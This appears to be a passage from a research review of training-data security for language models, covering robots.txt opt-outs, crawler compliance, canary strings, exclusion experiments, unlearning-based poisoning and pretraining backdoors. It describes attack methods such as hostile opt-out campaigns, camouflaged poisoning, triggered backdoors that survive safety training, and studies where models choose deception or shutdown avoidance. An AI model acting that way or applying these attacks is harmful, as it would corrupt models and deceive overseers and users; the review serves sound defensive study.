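Most of the gap between reputable and misinformation sites opened within a few months. In September 2023, 23 per cent of reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler. The share reached 50 per cent by January 2024 and nearly 60 per cent by May 2025, while among misinformation sites it rose from 4.6 to 9.2 per cent. In July 2024, a month after press reports that PerplexityBot had ignored robots.txt, 26 reputable publishers responded by changing their rules for the crawler from partial access to full refusal.

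This skew arose without any forgery. News publishers have work to protect or license, and staff who keep up with the names of new crawlers. The owners of misinformation sites mostly left their files unchanged. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues suggest that these owners may lack the awareness, skills or desire to restrict access.

Popularity could also explain the gap, since large sites refuse more often whatever they publish. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the refusing sites by their rank on Tranco, a research list of popular domains. The two groups looked alike down to about rank 10,000 but differed clearly below it, so the researchers concluded that popularity alone doesn't explain the gap. The evidence near the top is thin because only 14 working misinformation sites rank that high. Four of them (29 per cent) refused an AI crawler, about three times the rate for misinformation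 sites overall. Popularity therefore seems to matter, but the study did not separate it from an outlet's size or business model.

The 9.1 per cent refusal rate among misinformation sites is about what Liu and colleagues found for popular websites of every kind, so reputable news sites are the exception. A developer who obeys robots.txt therefore loses a larger share of good journalism than of nearly everything else. Ratings of media outlets can't show whether the developer also loses a larger share of good medical or technical reference text than of bad.

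Server-level blocking narrows the gap for at least one crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each home page under a neutral name and again under Anthropic's crawler names, and looked for sites that refused only the crawler requests. They found that 24.8 per cent of reputable sites and 25.6 per cent of misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot this way. Few of the misinformation sites mentioned ClaudeBot in robots.txt. Some may simply have bot protection from a hosting company, but they still block ClaudeBot, so the 3.0 per cent in the table understates how much misinformation it would fail to collect.

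### One setting, thousands of refusals

Large publishers mostly chose to opt out themselves, but on ordinary websites the company that supplies the software may have made the choice. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, tried to find out who had written each opt-out by crawling every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl. In October 2026 the crawl reached 3,445,751 sites, of which 45,837, or 1.3 per cent, opted out of AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic.

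Lawenda then compared the robots.txt files with known vendors' templates and with each other. A file counted as a vendor default if it matched a template that refuses training unless the owner changes it. Vendor defaults produced 78 per cent of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71 per cent on the Slovak one, but only 15 to 20 per cent in the other three countries. Lawenda introduced the term "delegated consent" for these cases.

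Shoptet, a company that runs online shops for merchants and writes their robots.txt files, accounts for most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs. About 60 per cent of its Czech shops carry the line `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, about 1 per cent carry a line that permits every use, and the rest have no such line. When Lawenda opened a trial shop in November 2026, the refusal of training was already selected. Archived captures show that 23 of 25 sampled shops acquired the line between mid-August and the first half of September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent and the Slovak rate from 2.94 to 0.88 per cent.

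Website owners rarely change the default setting, whether it allows or refuses AI crawlers. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, refuses them by default in its shops' files, and 95 per cent of its shops have the refusal in place. Where owners have to switch a refusal on, only 0.19 per cent of live Squarespace sites in the five countries and at most 2.1 per cent of sites behind Cloudflare have done so. Cloudflare's network is so large that even a small share is many websites. According to Rijo, Cloudflare said in September 2025 that more than 3.8 million domains used its managed robots.txt.

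An adversary could therefore put false refusals on a thousand shops by changing one hosted platform's default template, whereas doing the same on independent sites would require getting into a thousand servers or accounts. The opposite change would remove the refusal from every shop that had relied on the default. Developers get no warning, because their crawlers receive thousands of valid refusals from separate domains. Lawenda could trace such refusals to one decision only by comparing files across a country.

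Shoptet's default probably removed little text that a developer would miss, since most writing on a shop's website describes products. The same change by a company that hosts websites for clinics or local newspapers would cause a more serious loss. It could also affect a smaller language more than English, because fewer sites in that language would remain to replace the lost text.

### Sites missing from the surveys

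Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that refuse its crawler rarely appear in its archive, and a survey that uses a list of domains from the archive misses many of them. To measure the error, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry's complete list. Of the 7,787 that could be reached, 4.30 per cent opted out. The rate was 2.94 per cent among sites that were also on the Common Crawl list and 4.78 per cent among those missing from it. A survey using only the Common Crawl list would therefore have understated the Slovak opt-out rate by about a third.

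Refusals that name CCBot explain nearly all of the difference. They appear on 2.75 per cent of the missing sites but only 0.35 per cent of the listed ones, while other opt-outs are about equally common in both groups. Files written for one site account for 47 per cent of opt-outs in the random sample. Vendor defaults account for 30 per cent, which is still a large share for a handful of companies but well below the 71 per cent on the Slovak list. The Czech figure of 78 per cent is probably too high for the same reason, but only the Slovak registry publishes the list needed to check this.

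These surveys also show which opt-out signals are common enough to be useful to an adversary. In each of the five countries, robots.txt rules against named crawlers and Content Signals lines together make up more than 93 per cent of opt-outs, while TDMRep makes up at most 1.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues found the noai tag on 17 of the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2024.

### Which crawlers obey

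A false refusal keeps text only from developers whose crawlers respect it. Liu and colleagues tested compliance by setting up two small websites. One site's robots.txt refused every crawler with a wildcard, and the other's refused AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from their own pages and logged all requests from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting. Seven requested only robots.txt: those of Amazon, Apple, Anthropic and Common Crawl, Meta's training crawler, and OpenAI's GPTBot and search crawler. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which retrieves pages while ChatGPT answers a question, visited once without reading the file.

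The researchers also asked AI assistants to open the two sites. The crawlers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read the refusal and stopped. Of the 23 third-party crawlers behind apps in ChatGPT's store, one obeyed, one had a bug in how it fetched the file containing the refusal, one usually skipped the file, and 20 never fetched it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed about 3.9 million requests to 36 of their university's websites over 40 days in early 2025, including requests from 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, they changed robots.txt every two weeks. The first version allowed nearly everything, the second specified a 30-second delay between requests, the third disallowed everything except one directory, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. They exempted eight bots, mostly search engine crawlers,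 from the last two versions.

For the fourth version, they scored each bot by the share of its requests that went to robots.txt itself, the only file it could still fetch. Averaged over all requests, the score was just 26 per cent. Generic scraping tools and search crawlers pulled that average down, and the bots of the main AI developers varied a great deal:

| Crawler | Liu and colleagues: whole site refused | Kim and colleagues: whole site refused | Kim and colleagues: one directory open |
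|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Obeyed | 100% | 31% |
| ClaudeBot | Obeyed | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Obeyed | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | Obeyed on request; one unprompted visit without checking | 100% | 13% |
| Applebot | Obeyed | 4% | 44% |
| PerplexityBot | Did not visit | 20% | 90% |
| Bytespider | Read the file, ignored it | 3% | 0% |

The tests gave different results for Applebot, possibly because their files differed. Kim and colleagues' file named Googlebot and allowed it in. A crawler that follows Googlebot's rules when it isn't named itself would have treated that as permission.

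ChatGPT-User also looks inconsistent. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) ran a server whose robots.txt closed only one directory to it, then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page from that directory. The log for 28 March 2025 shows ChatGPT-User requesting robots.txt and then the forbidden page within the same second. Together, the three studies are consistent with ChatGPT-User honouring refusals of a whole site and mishandling partial ones. GPTBot's scores under Kim and colleagues' two files fit the same pattern. Platform defaults and short copied groups usually refuse the whole site, the kind of rule these crawlers obeyed best.

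Crawlers also differ in how often they check robots.txt. On three sites whose rules did not change, Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistant and AI search bots checked it every week. An owner who removes a false refusal may therefore wait much longer than the standard's 24 hours for some crawlers to detect the change.

Some of the apparent non-compliance may come from impostors, since any program can put a crawler's name in its requests. Kim and colleagues looked for bots with more than 90 per cent of their traffic from one network and a small remainder from others. They flagged 18 names, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot. More than 20 unexpected networks sent visits under the name Googlebot, but these made up only 33 of the 9,103 visits under that name. The true rate of impersonation may be higher, because the university was already filtering out suspicious visitors.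 The check can also give false alarms when a company rents servers from an unusual provider. At the measured rates, impostors could explain why a crawler scored 96 per cent for compliance rather than 100, but not why one scored 3 per cent.

These tests all took place between September 2024 and March 2025, and companies can change a crawler's behaviour at any time, but the results suggest that most large developers' training crawlers obey a site-wide refusal. In an exclusion attack, therefore, the developers who follow the rules are the ones who lose data. A company whose crawler ignores robots.txt still gets the hospital's dosing pages, though it may also collect the decoy pages that some sites serve to such crawlers.

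### Whether developers act on canary strings

It is harder to observe whether developers comply with canary strings, because the filtering happens inside their own software. Researchers can only ask a finished model to produce the string. The canary string from BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of language-model tests, is a long code that a model is very unlikely to guess. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce canary strings.

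Dave Orr confirmed that Google does not filter on canary strings and removes benchmark data by other methods. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini explained that Google searches for the text of the benchmark questions instead. This also catches documents that lack the string, such as a forum thread that discusses a question or a transcript of a model working through it. The commenter considered this stronger than filtering on the string, but would have preferred to do both. The post argues that it is weaker, since Google can only search for benchmarks it has thought to include.

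Anthropic's case is less clear. Its public statements often imply that it filters out documents containing canary strings, yet Claude Opus 4.5 had learned one. Anthropic may still have applied the filter. People quote these strings in blog posts and discussions, perhaps sometimes with a line break or a missing character, and a model might memorise a string from a few copies that an exact search missed.

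Google's method also partly protects against misuse. If someone pasted a canary string into the hospital's dosing page, a developer who filters on the string would drop the page, but one who looks for benchmark questions would find none and keep it.

### From a declared signal to a corpus

Surveys of websites count the signals that sites publish, and server logs count the pages that crawlers fetch, but neither measures what site owners want. In a survey of 203 artists by Liu and colleagues, 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. Most of them understood it after a short explanation, and three-quarters of those who did said they would probably use it. But of 293 artists' websites on Squarespace, which offers a simple switch for refusing AI crawlers, only 17 per cent had it turned on. Carbonmade, another host, refused GPTBot and CCBot for every artist in the sample whose site it hosted.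 An owner who objects to training may therefore have a robots.txt file that allows AI crawlers, while a host may refuse them on behalf of an owner who has never considered the matter.

Websites' written terms often contradict their robots.txt files as well. Cui and colleagues found 98 websites whose terms or policies forbid AI training. Only 43 of them fully blocked GPTBot in robots.txt, and 18 gave full access to all 13 training-related crawlers in the study. A manual check of news publishers found ten more websites with such terms. FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, contained 197,151 pages from 75 of these 108 sites. Crawlers could have collected all of those pages without disobeying robots.txt. In April 2024, 1,583 domains blocked GPTBot completely but gave full access to Common Crawl's CCBot. OpenAI could still obtain their text from Common Crawl's archive, so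 a survey that counts these domains as lost to OpenAI may be wrong.

Cui and colleagues tried to infer whether closed models had trained on text from sites that refused the relevant crawlers. They chose sentences from these sites and asked models to produce each one from the sentence before it. Of 1,796 sentences, Gemini 1.0 Pro produced close matches for 112 and Claude 3 Haiku for 95. These matches are weak evidence that a crawler ignored a refusal. The prompts to closed models included the words of the target sentence, which makes a close match much easier. The sentences also date from before 10 May 2023, when no site could yet refuse GPTBot or Google-Extended by name, so developers may have collected them before the refusals existed. The researchers also acknowledge that a developer could have bought or licensed the same text.

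The 60.0 and 9.1 per cent reported by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues are rates of refusal, and they make no claim about what any training corpus contains. Journalism from sites that refuse crawlers can still enter a corpus through licences, older crawls and copies on other sites, and quality filters can remove misinformation from sites that allow crawling. The shift in any one model's training data could therefore be much smaller than the odds formula implies.

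## Experiments that leave data out

Researchers can measure how opt-outs affect a model by training two models that differ only in whether their corpus includes the opted-out pages. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues did this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), using FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages drawn from Common Crawl. They checked each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025 and dropped the pages of any site that refused every crawler or at least one of 11 named AI crawlers, which removed 8 per cent of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on 100 billion tokens from the full corpus and the other on the same number from the filtered corpus.

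### The cost of obeying refusals

On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the compliant model averaged 42.8 per cent and the other model 42.5. Scores on single tests moved by up to five points, so a difference of 0.3 is noise. The models did differ in two narrower areas: facts that come from tables and lists, and questions with facts altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues think the compliant model did worse on altered facts because it had less journalism to learn from. If so, refusals by reputable news sites could make a model somewhat easier to mislead, even when its general scores stay the same.

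They also tested what would happen if the whole news industry refused. Removing 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus cut its tokens by about another 4 per cent, and the average score was 42.6. Scores on political claims and on facts that change over time didn't fall either.

Republished text probably explains much of this. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for documents that share a run of 50 words with the New York Times. They found such a run in 0.354 per cent of documents in the full corpus and 0.267 per cent in the compliant one, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained without the newspaper's own site. Some matches are only quotations, but many are whole articles on other sites. An exclusion attack on widely copied text would have the same problem.

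Medicine was the only subject where the refusing sites made a noticeable difference. In another set of runs, Fan and colleagues took a partly trained compliant model and finished its training with documents from large refusing sites added back, one subject at a time. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, the medical sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test built from biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0. They also raised the score on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back news or science sites instead changed either score by at most 1.1 points. But in a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the medical sites did not improve the PubMedQA score.

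The medical effect is therefore small, and it may partly reflect the amount of text removed. The nine medical sites, which include WebMD and Healthline, hold about 10 billion tokens, while the ten news sites hold about 1 billion. That concentration would help an adversary, because policy changes at nine websites could remove a large body of medical text. Larger models might also lose more than these did. Fan and colleagues point out that bigger models memorise more readily, and a model that has memorised little can't lose much when pages are removed.

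### Refusals applied to old crawls

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of the same rule for Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss research institutions. The team trained the larger of the two model sizes, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They ranked websites by how much text they contributed, took the top million each for English and for other languages, and fetched those sites' robots.txt files in January 2025. If a site blocked any of the listed crawlers, the team removed its text from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

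The English corpus shrank from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, a loss of about 8 per cent. The multilingual corpus shrank from 47 to 45 trillion, or about 4 per cent, and most of that loss was in widely used European languages. Sites blocked GPTBot more often than any other crawler. By the team's count, sites that blocked it accounted for 82 per cent of the documents removed from the English corpus and 75 per cent of those removed from the multilingual one.

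The retroactive rule helps owners who had no way to refuse AI training in 2015, but it also lets a false refusal remove much older pages. Under the IETF drafts, a preference covers only what a crawler fetches while the preference is in place. Under the Apertus rule, a false line on the hospital's server in January 2025 would have removed 12 years of its pages. Someone who bought an expired domain could also remove everything its former owner had published there from the training data, without ever having access to the original site. Blocking a single crawler on the list, such as Huawei's PanguBot, would be enough.

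When the Apertus team could not obtain a site's robots.txt file, they treated the site's text as usable, whereas under RFC 9309 a server error counts as a refusal.

### Tests that lose the same pages

A developer can notice missing knowledge only if its tests cover it, and publishers' opt-outs have started to affect which questions the tests include. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question test of the facts a model can recall without searching the web. They started with the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA and removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664. They then dropped 809 of those (30.4 per cent) because the reference pages belonged to publishers that use the robots.txt controls offered by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. They reasoned that many of the questions are so obscure that only a few websites may contain the answer.

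This cut barely changed the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 54.4 to 55.0. Those figures imply a score of roughly 53 on the dropped questions, so the model answered them almost as accurately as the others. It may have learned the facts from other sites, from licensed text or from pages that Google crawled before the publishers refused.

The practice could still hide a real loss. Suppose false refusals removed both reference sites for the unusual drug in the earlier example. A test-maker who followed the same rule as Haas and colleagues would delete the questions about that drug, so the developer's score would not reflect the loss.

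### Removing a topic

Fan and colleagues removed 8 per cent of a corpus by site and found almost no general effect. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed a similar share by topic and produced a model that lacked knowledge of that topic. For safety, they wanted to release models with little knowledge of biology that could be used in weapons, and to make that knowledge hard to add by retraining.

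To remove one topic from a model's training data, researchers compiled a list of technical terms from papers on it and dropped every document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, repeating some of the remaining text to make up the lost volume. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed topic, they scored close to chance when they had to rate each answer separately rather than choose from a list. Further training did not readily restore the missing knowledge, even after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

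Which documents are removed matters more than how many. Suppose a corpus has a million pages and 1,000 of them discuss a particular drug. Deleting 80,000 pages at random would leave about 920 of the 1,000. Deleting only the pages about the drug would remove all 1,000, but just 0.1 per cent of the corpus.

This mechanism does not depend on the topic being dangerous. Results in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) show it affecting medicine. Glarou and Jaggi studied a way to suppress a topic more deeply by periodically training the model to predict medical text badly. Only the developer could do that, but they also trained ordinary filtered models for comparison. They ranked the documents in FineWeb-Edu by medical content and removed the highest-ranked until 20 per cent of the tokens were gone. The table gives the change in each filtered model's loss compared with an unfiltered model of the same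 size. A higher loss means the model gives a lower probability to the right text or answer.

| Parameters | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 224 million | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 1,030 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |

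At every size, the models became much worse at medicine and somewhat worse at biology, the field closest to it, while their general performance hardly changed. A developer who checked only general performance would have seen no problem, or even a slight improvement.

A small amount of further training may repair part of the damage. After training on about 100,000 tokens of text from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, the largest filtered model's loss on such text returned to the level of the unfiltered model. Those tokens equal roughly 0.0005 per cent of the amount it had already trained on. But a model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its style and vocabulary, without learning the facts it missed. O'Brien and colleagues tested for facts, and their models still lacked them after training on about 3,000 times as much text. The two studies differ in topic and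 model size, so the comparison is loose, but a developer probably couldn't restore the hospital's dosing advice with a small amount of general medical text.

A model can also make up for some missing knowledge by looking things up. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when they were given one. A chatbot with web search could still give the correct dose if it retrieved the hospital's page. It could not if the hospital's training opt-out also blocked retrieval, as Google plans for sites that use the shared training token without mentioning Google-Extended.

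All of these filters were far more thorough than an opt-out campaign could be. O'Brien and colleagues checked the text of each document, so their filter would also catch copies, quotations and forum discussions, while an opt-out covers only the site that carries it. For a common drug, with thousands of pages on unrelated sites, a campaign's effect would probably be much closer to Fan and colleagues' result than to the results of the topic filters. The topic filters are a better guide for subjects that depend on a handful of sites that few people copy.

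### Removing text about AI

Leaving text out of training data can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse when its training data contains many stories about AI systems behaving badly. They wrote 4,174 short scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an action acceptable to the people in charge and one that involves something like deceiving them, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in how much text about AI their training data included.

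The researchers trained one model on a corpus from which they had removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent machines and beings. They replaced the removed text, 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, by repeating other documents. Two more models trained on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, equal to about 1 per cent of the data, that showed AI systems choosing either well or badly. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model picked the bad action, before any chatbot training. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the middle column but not those in the right column.

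| Training data | Scenarios that the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text clearly changed the model's choices, and the results suggest that models would behave slightly better if every site that discusses AI opted out of training. An adversary who wanted to make models behave worse would have to remove the favourable accounts of AI and leave the unfavourable ones, which Tice and colleagues did not try.

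Adding bad examples was also a weak way to cause harm. It raised the rate of bad choices by only six points and had no effect on scenarios that the documents didn't cover. After all the models went through the same chatbot training, the one with the bad examples made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The effect of the good examples lasted better. When the chatbots were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

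The researchers trained each version only once, and a choice between two written options is a crude measure of behaviour. They also found that synthetic documents had the most effect when they came near the end of the training that precedes chatbot training. This may matter for exclusion, because developers often save their best text for that stage. A refusal that thins out a small, high-quality collection could therefore do more damage than the collection's share of the tokens suggests.

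### Deletion requests as a weapon

The experiments closest to using data removal as a deliberate attack involve deletion requests made after a model has been trained. Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people the right to have companies delete their data, and regulators' guidance suggests that this right may extend to models trained on it. Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The most reliable method is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, but many researchers are looking for approximations that need less computation.

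Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Poison*, showed how an attacker could exploit this process against an image classifier. The attacker wants the classifier to mislabel one particular picture, and contributes two small groups of images to the training set. The poison images push the classifier towards the wrong label for that picture, and the camouflage images push it back. The attack then has four steps:

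1. The attacker adds both groups to the clean training data.
2. The developer trains the classifier. The two groups cancel out, so it labels the target picture correctly and passes its tests.
3. The attacker asks the developer to delete the camouflage images.
4. The developer deletes them and retrains. Only the poison remains, and the classifier now mislabels the picture.

The cancellation is easiest to see in a simple classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for image x, let y be the label, and let the training loss be −y·f(x). For each poison image, the attacker adds a camouflage copy with the opposite label, which contributes +y·f(x). The sum is

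−y·f(x) + y·f(x) = 0

whatever the classifier's parameters are, so the pair has no influence on training. When the developer deletes the copy, −y·f(x) is left and the poison takes effect.

Anyone who inspected the data might notice those reversed labels. For neural networks, Di and colleagues therefore kept every label correct and changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see. They calculated the changes so that training on the poison images would move the network in nearly the same direction as training on the target picture with the wrong label. The camouflage images instead support the right label. The attack worked on three image collections, both when the developer retrained from scratch and when the developer used one of the approximate methods. Its main attraction is that the attacker can choose when it takes effect. In the researchers' example, someone prepares a social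 media platform's filter to pass an indecent picture of a politician, then sends the deletion request just before an election.

Later work loosened some of the requirements. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker restores a backdoor through deletion requests and needs no access to the developer's model to prepare the images. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and P., 2025), the attacker spreads a weak signal through the training data and then activates it by asking for clean examples to be deleted, so anyone inspecting the deleted items would find nothing wrong.

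Other attackers send harmful unlearning requests without planting anything beforehand. *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) shows how to choose such requests, whether the attacker sends them all together or over time. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) exploited the assumption in unlearning systems that the data in a request was in the training set. In their paper, *Unlearn and Burn*, requests that look much like genuine ones severely reduce accuracy. The attack in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) is the nearest to an exclusion attack, because it targets harmless data that is especially informative. None of the passive poison detectors that the researchers evaluated on a standard image collection could pick out this data, which contains no poison.

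Much of this does not apply to opt-outs made before training. Camouflage is useful only if there are two models, because it hides the poison while the developer tests the earlier one. If an owner opts out from the start, the camouflage never enters any model, and the owner could achieve the same thing by not publishing it. The closest equivalent would occur if a developer trained a new model each year on the same archive and rechecked every robots.txt file first, since a page could then be used to train one model and left out of the next.

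The attacks also require a precision that nobody is likely to achieve against a large language model. Di and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the classifier's design and can calculate how each image affects it, for example by holding a copy of the training data. A web publisher has neither that knowledge nor that ability, and can't be sure that deduplication and quality filters will keep both the poison and its camouflage. Attacks that rely on the flaws of approximate unlearning don't apply when the developer leaves a page out of the training data.

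One lesson does apply to opt-outs. A developer who checks that a document is harmless still doesn't know whether removing it is harmless. Requests are harder to check for opt-outs than for deletions, because a crawler reading a robots.txt file can't ask anyone for proof, whereas a deletion system could ask whoever sent the request.

### A hostile campaign in pretraining

None of these researchers simulated a hostile opt-out campaign in pretraining. Fan and colleagues came closest by simulating an industry-wide news opt-out, but they removed every publisher on their list and planted no text to replace the missing articles. The topic filters used by O'Brien and colleagues and by Glarou and Jaggi show what removing a topic completely can do, but no adversary could get every page on a topic opted out.

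A direct test would be affordable at the model sizes these teams used. Researchers could pick a narrow subject, remove its best sites as if they had opted out, and leave altered copies of their pages in the corpus. They would need to compare the resulting model with one trained after removing the same number of pages at random, and with one trained on the full corpus plus the altered copies. They would also have to vary how many good pages remained elsewhere, since republication seems to have protected Fan and colleagues' models.

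A model would not necessarily learn the altered version just because the true one was missing. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar when they added machine-written documents with false biology to the last stage of training, hoping to obscure what knowledge remained. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the forbidden topic. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that they contradicted one another too much to teach any consistent falsehood. A copyist who changes the same doses in the same way on every page would avoid those contradictions.

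## Experiments that put poisoned data in

The copyist who alters the hospital's doses is planting text, which researchers have studied for far longer than exclusion. Their experiments test how much bad text a model has to be trained on before its behaviour changes, which the odds formula does not cover. The amount depends a great deal on what the attacker wants.

### Four goals

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning and sorted the attacks into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor types. Planting a false claim in a chatbot is a fourth goal, worthwhile to attackers because the claim affects everyone who asks the chatbot about the subject.

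| Goal | Effect on the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | More errors on inputs of every kind | A spam filter starts blocking ordinary email |
| Errors on chosen inputs | Wrong answers for a few inputs, normal answers otherwise | A classifier mislabels one particular photograph |
| Backdoor | A planted behaviour whenever a trigger appears | A chatbot writes gibberish after a secret phrase |
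| Changed belief | A false or slanted answer for anyone who asks | A chatbot recommends the wrong dose |

To use a backdoor, an attacker normally has to poison the training data and later get the trigger into the model's input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) divides attacks mainly by whether they need this second step. Changing a model's belief doesn't need it, and is the closest match to what the copyist is trying to do.

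Attacks also differ in what the attacker controls. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish changing the labels of training examples, changing the inputs, and changing both. They add that developers train language models in several stages, each of which an attacker can exploit. Cinà and colleagues also consider what the attacker knows, which ranges from full knowledge of the model and its data to guesses based on a substitute model. A web publisher controls every word of a page, but doesn't know the model's design, can't choose when the model trains on the page, and has no access to the private data used in later stages.

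Cinà and colleagues express the attacker's budget as the fraction of the training data that the attacker manipulates. This measure works poorly for exclusion attacks because the removed pages aren't in the corpus to be counted.

### Why researchers counted in percentages

The field began with small models. Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which researchers filled spam messages with words from legitimate email, so that a filter trained on them would treat real mail as spam. By 2012 others had poisoned support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier. Later in the decade researchers turned to neural networks that classify images, where a small patch in the corner of a picture could serve as a trigger. They could retrain these networks cheaply and often. Pretraining a large language model is much more expensive, so most early attacks on such models poisoned the smaller datasets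 that developers use afterwards for fine-tuning.

In this period, researchers usually stated how much data an attacker could poison as a percentage of the training data. Cinà and colleagues, for example, class up to 10 per cent as small and up to 30 per cent as medium. A percentage is a sensible measure for attacks that degrade a model's general performance, because the good examples counteract the bad ones. It also seems to allow fair comparison between datasets of different sizes.

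Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) showed in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that it isn't fair to compare attacks tested on image collections of different sizes, even when the same percentage of each collection is poisoned. When they kept the poison at 1 per cent and changed the size of the collection, the attacks' success rates changed with no consistent trend.

Their other tests show that an attack's success rate can depend heavily on the test conditions. One well-known attack slightly alters poison images until the network represents them much like the target picture. It worked 92 per cent of the time in roughly its original set-up. The rate fell to 51 per cent under more common training methods, to below 20 per cent when the attacker didn't know the network's design, and to 7 per cent when the researchers flipped the target picture from left to right.

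### Poison that survives safety training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to poison the pretraining data of language models and then track its effects through the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, or 100 million tokens. They then trained the models on clean data, first on examples of helpful and safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

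The researchers tested four attacks separately. The first was meant to make the model write gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger. An answer counted as gibberish if another language model gave its average token a probability below 1 per cent. After all the chatbot training, the poisoned models wrote gibberish in response to up to 100 per cent of prompts with the trigger, and behaved like clean models when the trigger was absent.

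The second attack makes the model repeat its prompt, which may contain a company's confidential instructions. This attack also survived, and in models above 1 billion parameters it extracted more text than a good handwritten attack on a clean model. The third attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Safety training removed that effect, although the trigger still caused many broken answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had relatively little pretraining, weren't capable enough to learn such a complex pattern.

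The fourth attack changed the models' beliefs without using a trigger. The researchers chose 50 pairs of products, such as two brands of printer, and 50 pairs for factual comparison, such as the areas of Texas and California. For each pair they wrote 40 questions with answers that favoured one side, and kept ten more questions for testing. In the factual pairs, the favoured side was always wrong. On the test questions, the poisoned models were consistently more likely to favour the planted answer. This is the best direct evidence that planted text could teach a chatbot a wrong dose, though the test only compared the probabilities of two prepared answers.

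Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack. It worked about as well at 0.01 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, and still clearly worked at 0.001 per cent, or 1 million tokens, but not at 0.0001 per cent. Every model in the study trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether the percentage of poison or the absolute amount mattered.

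### A near-constant number of documents

A larger corpus protects developers if an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, but not if it needs a fixed number of documents. The larger Apertus model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so an attack that needed 0.1 per cent of the corpus would require 15 billion tokens, the equivalent of many thousands of long books.

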